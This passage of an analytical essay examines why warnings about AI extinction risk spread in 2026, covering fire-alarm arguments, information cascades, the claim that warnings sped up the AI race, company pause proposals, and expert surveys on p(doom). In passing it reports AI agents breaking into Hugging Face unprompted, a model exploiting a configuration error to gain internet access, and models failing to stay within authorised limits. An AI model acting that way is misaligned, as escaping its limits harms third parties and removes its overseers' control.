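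How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what else they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will be unable to control much more capable agents, and that an attack like this is three times as likely if that is true. She should raise her estimate to 25%. A colleague who also starts at 10%, but blames a careless set-up and thinks the attack was equally likely either way, should stay at 10%. If a thousand people sign a letter because of the attack, they are all responding to the same piece of evidence.

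Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some reason to doubt that incidents will settle the argument. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Guests on opposite sides disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expects countermeasures to follow every new threat, and he could see the Hugging Face incident as another such threat. But podcast guests have public positions to defend, and incidents may persuade undecided researchers more easily.

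The warnings are also mostly about AI that does not exist yet. After estimating the extinction risk, Evan Hubinger wrote in a second post that he thinks the risk from present models is low (reproduced in Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and says it is happening faster than Anthropic expected. His evidence is the speed of progress, so he would presumably be worried even if Hugging Face had never been hacked.

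### Waiting for a fire alarm

If the danger was foreseeable, it is odd that so few people warned of it earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered an explanation in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most things as well as a person can.

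Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10% of the time.

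Yudkowsky thinks the students didn't want to look panicky. Each glanced at the others, who looked calm because they were also trying not to look panicky. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A fire alarm ends it, even though most alarms are false and an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

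Yudkowsky argued that AGI would never have such an alarm, partly because even the people who build a technology can't tell how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively gave examples, one of which was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes.

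People can also explain away any advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that AI had come a long way, or that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky expected such arguments to continue until someone switched on an AGI, so he thought that anyone waiting for a clear signal was in effect choosing to do nothing.

He also predicted that any general panic would be "uncorrelated with real timelines except by total coincidence". He expected a Hollywood film to set it off and people to focus on trivial dangers. If he was right, widespread fear is no sign that the danger is near, which is a problem for people who see the alarm of 2026 as a response to real danger.

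He seems to have been partly wrong. A real incident preceded the alarm of 2026, and many people feared extinction, which is not a trivial concern. He also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against alarmism until the end. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and The Irish Times reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed him.

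### Leaving one at a time

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubted that they need a fire alarm to overcome it. Grace (2021) pointed out that even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang.

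In her account, concern usually grows by small steps. In a building that may be on fire, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and someone gets up to look. The first person to leave risks looking silly, but each departure makes the next one less embarrassing. Concern about genetic engineering grew in roughly this way in the 1970s. A few scientists worried about some experiments, and although others opposed these scientists throughout, the concern spread until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety.

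The history of AI warnings fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. It runs from a philosopher's book through open letters and resignations to a petition by company staff, with no single moment that convinced everyone. Grace also thought a statement by a respected person could have more effect than a technical advance, because that person takes responsibility for the judgement. This may help explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation, which important staff still at Anthropic endorsed, had more effect than the earlier resignations Nolan (2026) compares it with in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

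People in a crowd can also leave a building one by one when there is no fire. The room in the experiment was not burning, and Grace took seriously the possibility that groups are right to stay calm and that people on their own are too jumpy.

Students who had stayed put said afterwards that they hadn't thought the smoke was from a fire. Most had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected a truth gas. If they were being honest, the calm of the people around them had changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to show. Similarly, some AI researchers who said nothing in 2020 may have been hiding their fear, while others may have felt none because their colleagues were relaxed.

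### Big bang, low bar

Yudkowsky and Grace both ask why people hold back. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price asks how likely a disaster has to be before it deserves public discussion.

1. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction could cost eight billion lives. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want to set the risk aside, just as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal court because convicting an innocent person is so bad.
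3. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights. This is a crude upper limit on the risk that anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.
4. Some of the leading scientists in AI, though by no means all, put the risk far higher than that.
5. To dismiss them, a critic would have to be extremely confident that they are wrong, and no critic has the evidence for such confidence.
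6. The risk therefore deserves serious public attention, even if it is unlikely.

Price was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such warnings fearmongering. He compares the editors to the managers who ignored their engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing seven people. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

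The same reasoning seems to let anyone demand attention by imagining a bad enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. However unlikely the mugger is to pay, he can always promise more. Price grants that the worry is reasonable, but answers that decision-makers should rely on experts to filter out silly claims, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

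An earlier scare shows how such a filter can work. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A few physicists looked into the claim and refuted it with little effort, pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without doing any harm. Price's low bar applies to whether a warning gets attention, and the bar for shutting down a project can be much higher.

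Nobody can dismiss the AI claim that way, because there is no long record of harmless superintelligence. The claim could remain credible indefinitely, as the objection predicts a well-designed scare story would.

Price's argument is also vulnerable to information cascades, because it relies on experts, who could inflate their risk estimates by copying one another. This barely weakens his conclusion. Even if a stated risk of 10% were a thousand times too high, the true figure would be 1 in 10,000, which is still a thousand times the aviation rate. But an argument that holds despite so large an error gives little guidance on how much to spend or what to do. A long pause might also carry a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster, perhaps by leaving the most advanced AI to the least careful government. Under Price's principle both risks deserve attention, so people need other arguments to weigh one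 against the other.

### What staff said in private

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift of 2026 is a preference cascade, in which people voice worries they already had. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, from September 2026, he wrote that people were "finally" admitting they thought AI might kill everyone even before Coxon resigned, and that the resignation turned the cascade into "an avalanche".

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's own staff. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat after Coxon's post, according to The Irish Times. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public." *The Singularity Paradox* points out that Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before.

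One weakness of these messages as evidence is that the employees wrote them after the resignation, and people who have recently changed their minds often remember having held their new view all along. The July letter is better in that respect because it came six weeks earlier. But staff signed it after the Hugging Face attack, and it included no question about extinction, so it does not show how many of them already feared extinction in, say, 2024.

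The group chat also differs from the secrecy Kuran described in Iran, where opponents of the Shah did not know how many others agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers apparently knew what their colleagues thought and held back only in front of outsiders, where speaking could lose them a job or a friendship.

Mowshowitz thinks the silence of current employees also refutes the view that the warnings are advertising. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published interviews with current and former company staff, mostly former, about their personal views on existential risk. Mowshowitz says that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current employees from talking, especially at Anthropic. He argues that if a company wanted to spread such fears, it would not silence the employees who hold them, and the most worried would not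 feel they had to resign before speaking.

This is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic staged the September warnings, but a weaker one against the broader charge of fear-based marketing. Most companies, whatever they sell, restrict what staff tell the press. An executive might be happy to issue carefully worded warnings himself but dread a researcher's blunt ones just before a share sale. The pressure also has limits, since Hubinger spoke while employed at Anthropic and Neel Nanda spoke while employed at Google DeepMind. Nanda called a chance of extinction of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

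Other insiders describe a change of mind. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He wrote this hours before Coxon's post, so he can't have been copying it, and his wording suggests the fear was new rather than one he had kept to himself. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano, newly appointed to OpenAI's board, wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Christiano had worried about AI for years, so the change was probably in how soon he expected trouble.

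### Telling the two cascades apart

In a preference cascade, people who were already privately worried start to say so publicly, whereas in an availability cascade people become worried as they hear the claim repeated. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 5 warn publicly one year and 35 the next. If this were a preference cascade, anonymous surveys would show about 40 worried researchers in both years, but if it were an availability cascade, they might show 10 in the first year and 40 in the second.

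New evidence could produce the same rise from 10 to 40, but the timing can also help distinguish its effect from that of repetition. Worry caused by evidence should jump after an incident or a technical advance, especially among people who understand it, whereas worry caused by repetition should follow the amount of coverage, even in months when nothing new happens.

Among researchers, the worry clearly came first. AI Impacts surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 each found a median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction, and more than a third of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%. Hubinger's figure would not have stood out. The median also stayed the same after the open letters of spring 2023, whereas one would expect it to rise if repetition was driving belief. But most respondents did not work at the leading companies, and a survey from 2023 cannot show what happened to private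 opinion after Hugging Face. The results were also public, so researchers had hardly kept their worry secret, though a statistic is easier to overlook than a named person resigning.

An availability cascade is more plausible among the public, because they had no inside knowledge to conceal. In an essay that Willison (2026) summarises, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill recalls causing unjustified panic among less technical people when he was young, and thinks AI researchers are now doing the same with vague extrapolations.

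Polls give this view only limited support. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. In autumn 2026, the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The questions differ, so the three-point gap means little, but the polls show no sign of a large rise in concern over three years of warnings.

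Public belief in the danger may have risen before 2024. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. The warnings of spring 2023 could have contributed to that rise, but so could the spread of ChatGPT over the same period, and Pew did not ask about extinction.

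The importance voters attach to AI changed much faster than belief in the danger. Shor found that it had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, although AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. That looks more like agenda setting than an availability cascade. The case for a cascade will be much stronger if belief in the danger climbs over the following months without another incident or technical advance.

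## The view that sincere warnings speed up the race

A person who hears that AI could end humanity may respond by building it, if they also believe that somebody will build it regardless and that some builders would be more careful than others. Several critics think this has happened repeatedly. They mostly accept that the warnings are sincere, but complain that the warnings brought forward what the speakers feared.

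### How a warning recruits a builder

Most warnings contain two claims, that AI will be immensely powerful and that people may fail to control it. Listeners can accept the first and discount the second. An investor who does so sees an enormous market, and a general sees a weapon that an enemy might get first. A founder may accept both claims and conclude that she had better build it before someone reckless does. Their spending produces stronger systems, which prompt alarmed researchers to issue new warnings.

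The formula given earlier, *e* / (1 − *r*), includes better AI in *e*, as an outside cause of warnings. If past warnings helped raise the money for that better AI, some of *e* should be counted in *r* instead, and anyone who looks only at press coverage and research grants will underestimate the strength of the loop.

Suppose only one laboratory is working on a dangerous technology, and a well-meaning founder thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if it finishes first but only a 10% chance if her own firm does. If she enters and each firm is equally likely to win, her estimate of the overall risk falls to 15%. But competition also gives both firms a reason to hurry. If hurrying raises each firm's risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is worse than if she had stayed out. With these numbers, entering helps only if competition raises the risks by less than a third.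 It also helps only if she really is more careful than the people she distrusts, and the next founder will also believe that he is more careful than the firms already competing.

### Marcus's own goal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, made the best-known version of the charge in March 2026. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that people who announced that AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down and "instead have only accelerated it" by giving AI companies free publicity. By his account, investors made those companies rich on a promise they had yet to keep, and the White House came to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Governments then began using unreliable software in war. Marcus does not think the campaigners intended any of this, and he shares their wish to prepare, since even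 ten or twenty years would not be long.

He also thinks their forecasts were badly wrong. He quotes a draft he wrote in summer 2025, in which he said he was hard-pressed to find any domain where language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which weakens that part of his case.

The race argument does not depend on Marcus's view that language models are a dead end. If he is right, the warnings wasted investors' money and left soldiers with bad tools, but if language models lead to something dangerous, the warnings hastened a catastrophe, which is far worse. His conclusion therefore ought to worry people who disagree with him about the technology more than it worries him. But he does not show that any particular investor or official acted because of a warning. Even about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth,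 his main example, he says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible.

### The Pentagon dispute

The example comes from Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) reproduces long extracts from his essay. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's advertisements all day and is then driven past a McDonald's. Mock argues that campaigners spent years telling Washington that AI was the hinge of history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. He says they expected officials to respond sensibly and did not plan for an impulsive one who would hear this and want the technology.

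News reports support the sequence of events. Hegseth wanted full discretion over how the military used Claude, without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*, he threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for companies run by foreign adversaries, and set a deadline of five o'clock on a Friday. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) dates the designation to 27 February.

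The reports do not establish the motive Mock describes. The Pentagon was already a customer, and a customer can resent a supplier's conditions without believing that AI is a turning point in history. The military reportedly used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in its attack on Iran at about the same time, so it had reason to value what the software could already do. Marcus goes further than Mock and writes that governments have taken the technology "by force". But a blacklist excludes a supplier, even if Hegseth first threatened to use one to get his way.

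What people in defence read is better evidence that warnings reach defence officials. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* discusses a popular essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that AGI would give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". It also discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A strategist who believed either work would want AGI sooner. But the article also notes that such fears are widely shared among defence intellectuals, who may have had them already.

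The administration's early statements partly fit Mock's account, in which officials accept that AI will be powerful but dismiss the danger. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance had accepted the power and dismissed the danger, but he could equally well have got the idea that AI would be powerful from a sales presentation as from a warning.

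### OpenAI, 2015

The founding of OpenAI is a better test, because its founders' emails later became public through litigation. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had recently paid for research on AI safety. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, said that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit and the researchers would get start-up pay.

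This is almost exactly the founder's reasoning above. Altman and Musk started OpenAI at the end of that year. The Decoder quotes an email from February 2016 in which Musk told another co-founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared a victory for its supposed philosophy of one mind ruling the world. Fear of AI was mixed with fear of a rival from the start, and the rival is more prominent in the private emails.

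The rivalry then created a need for money. OpenAI had begun as a safer alternative to a rich company, and to remain an alternative it had to become rich itself. *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Musk insisted OpenAI raise "billions" of dollars to be relevant compared with Google, and that he supported turning it into a business.

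Altman had an incentive to sound afraid in these emails, because he was asking for help from a man known to fear AI. Both sides of a lawsuit also chose which messages to publicise, and OpenAI did so partly to show that Musk had favoured profit. But the blog post predates Altman's request, and it would be odd to invent a fear of extinction in order to found a charity.

Altman himself has made the race argument. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The comment was partly a jab at a critic, and Altman may have embellished the story over eight years. But unlike Marcus, he helped found OpenAI and knew first-hand how the decision was made. If he is right about DeepMind, warnings helped to create OpenAI and also DeepMind, the laboratory that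 had frightened OpenAI's founders.

### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. There is less public evidence of their motives at the time. When the company announced its first large funding round that May, it spoke of building more reliable general AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the founders faced a dilemma, because refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They hoped to show that a careful company could succeed and so make its competitors compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He wrote this favourable account of his own intentions five years later, as the company's chief executive.

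Anthropic's conduct offers some independent evidence. The company said in March 2023 that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That would have been a strange choice if the founders had simply wanted to win. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic released Claude too. In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

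Together, the two facts suggest that the founders were sincere but joined the race anyway. Their plan required a leading model, because other companies would have no reason to copy the safety practices of a firm that was losing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Amodei's company was winning.

### Products would have drawn money anyway

The obvious reply is that people finance AI because it makes money. Karpf blames competition for market share and investors' money, and fear of extinction plays no part in his explanation. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on translation. ChatGPT later attracted customers because it could write their emails. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. States have also competed over computer chips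 and telephone networks, though no one warned that these would end humanity.

This reply works better for the years after ChatGPT than for those before it. In 2015 there was no product, and OpenAI's donors expected no return. Google, which did have commercial motives, showed a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release a public rival to ChatGPT until March 2023. OpenAI seems to have made Google hurry. But someone else, perhaps a start-up whose founders had never read Bostrom, could have done the same a year or two later.

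### Brakes

Another reply is that by 2026 warnings had begun to slow the race. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", so they wanted an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

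The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to do so. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a competitor, valued the letter for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does.

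Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind after AI began improving much faster, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors, and after the Hugging Face agents behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both reasons concern systems that his own industry had built, which is the last step in the loop that Marcus describes.

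He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

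The same day, Altman promised to match the first step, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Nine days after the essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Whatever its merits, the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against the second step.

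Companies also stopped work. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group. It paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

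OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that warnings slow AI development, because a company whose agents keep escaping has reason to pause even without warnings of extinction. Anthropic's delay is better evidence. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued. Eleven days before the essay, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing in history, so it had far more money for later models even as it postponed this one.

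### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the September proposal within two days. He answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to competition with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive.

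Little has changed since October. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, which would be a broader refusal. His government was willing to slow only China's AI development, and days earlier his Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres in five other countries.

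The companies asked again on 30 November. Amodei wanted Congress to consider making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. It also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. On 3 December the White House met companies that had signed its voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the measures they agreed to, including an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None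 of the listed measures limits how fast a company may proceed.

Trump would probably have wanted to beat China at AI even without the warnings, because he has treated other technologies as contests with China. He would therefore be a weak example for Mock to cite of an official who heard that AI was powerful and ignored the rest of the warning.

### AI's speed without the warnings

Whether warnings sped up the race depends on what would have happened without them. Marcus's side would have to show that warnings led particular people to build AI, and that nobody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. The OpenAI emails are strong evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the second. Suppose OpenAI brought modern chatbots forward by two years, and there was an even chance that someone else would have founded a similar laboratory for commercial reasons at the same time. The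 expected speed-up from the warnings is then one year. Anthropic's delay of six weeks, at one company, is less than an eighth of that. If these invented numbers are anywhere near right, such delays have so far offset little of the speed-up.

People who think the warnings made no difference would have to show that AI would have developed on the same schedule without them. They might cite Meta, which has spent on the same scale as its competitors even though Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for years, scoffs at the idea that AI could cause extinction. But Meta's spending since 2022 was partly a response to ChatGPT, and so to OpenAI, which makes it weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Evidence from before 2022 would be more useful, such as internal plans showing when Google meant to release a chatbot.

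If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about safety from the weak models of 2023, the important measure may be the time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones, rather than the date dangerous AI arrives. A race that brought both forward by two years would leave that interval unchanged, but one that brought only the dangerous models forward would shorten it. To prove that the interval had shrunk, Marcus's side would need records of companies cutting tests short or launching models earlier because a competitor was about to release something. Their opponents would need records showing that the tests took as long as planned.

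## How independent expert estimates of extinction are

Many researchers now state their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The more independently they reached their estimates, the more their agreement adds to the case for worrying.

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* experts' estimates is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, which is too small to notice in a single pair, a thousand experts are only as reliable as about ten independent ones, and adding more experts would never raise that number above ten. Copying raises ρ, as it did in the line of people behind Ann and Ben, and so does any other influence that experts share, such as a teacher, a misleading paper or a badly worded question.

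### How beliefs spread within AI safety

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnographic study of AI safety in the journal *First Monday*. They examined how the field produces and spreads its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. The study covered online communities and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, the research centre where they worked. They conclude that AI safety is an epistemic community, a network of people who share methods, standards of evidence and goals, and whose expertise policymakers draw on. Much of this community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

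Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the influence of online communities and career advice with an imaginary computer science student who has ethical worries about her subject. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to make a career of reducing the risk, so she takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Nobody has pressured her, but her friends, reading and career now all come from the same community. She also has a reason to recruit others. *Now What?*, a forum post about building up the field, describes the reasoning as "If I can get two other people like me into this field", my impact doubles. The post compares this to a pyramid scheme, because if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the research. People recruited for their similarity to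 existing members may also be less likely to form independent estimates of extinction risk.

Newcomers learn from forecasts which estimates are respectable. Someone who has no view and sees experts give figures from 5% to 20% will probably choose a number in that range. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Impacts surveys. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to Grace's *FAQ*.

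Researchers learn partly from papers which problems are considered important. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, because journals and conferences take months. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that even people who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. It also describes a boom in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the boom "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Such fashions can also end, and Google DeepMind later cut back some of its own interpretability work.

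Prize competitions pay people to think about a question the organisers have chosen. In 2024 AI Impacts announced $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. Entrants did not have to believe that AI was dangerous, but the question matters mainly if machines will soon do much of people's thinking, and someone who spends a month on it may start to assume they will.

Ahmed and colleagues did not closely study rival communities, such as researchers who work on bias in AI, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economists also read the same textbooks and hire one another's students. A belief that someone learned from friends can still be true, but it is unwise to count the friends' agreement as independent evidence.

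### The 5% figure

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). Each respondent saw one randomly chosen question out of three about extinction. Nearly all respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the final column comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

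| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of such AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |

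According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all said much the same thing, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median, or middle estimate, but IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called it the mean, although the mean was about three times as high. The result also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, but the headlines left that out.

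Respondents disagreed widely, and 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. The range is even wider among prominent researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If everyone in the field were copying everyone else, we would expect much less disagreement.

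The wording also affected the answers. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one of the ways the second could happen. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the wording is the most likely reason. In another study, estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower when people were given examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 than 5.

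### The critics and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. But the three extinction questions did not include that assumption, and their mean answers were higher than the mean for the question that did. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and later regretted it, because it never specified how AI would kill everyone. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, since two people who both write 10% may have different disasters in mind.

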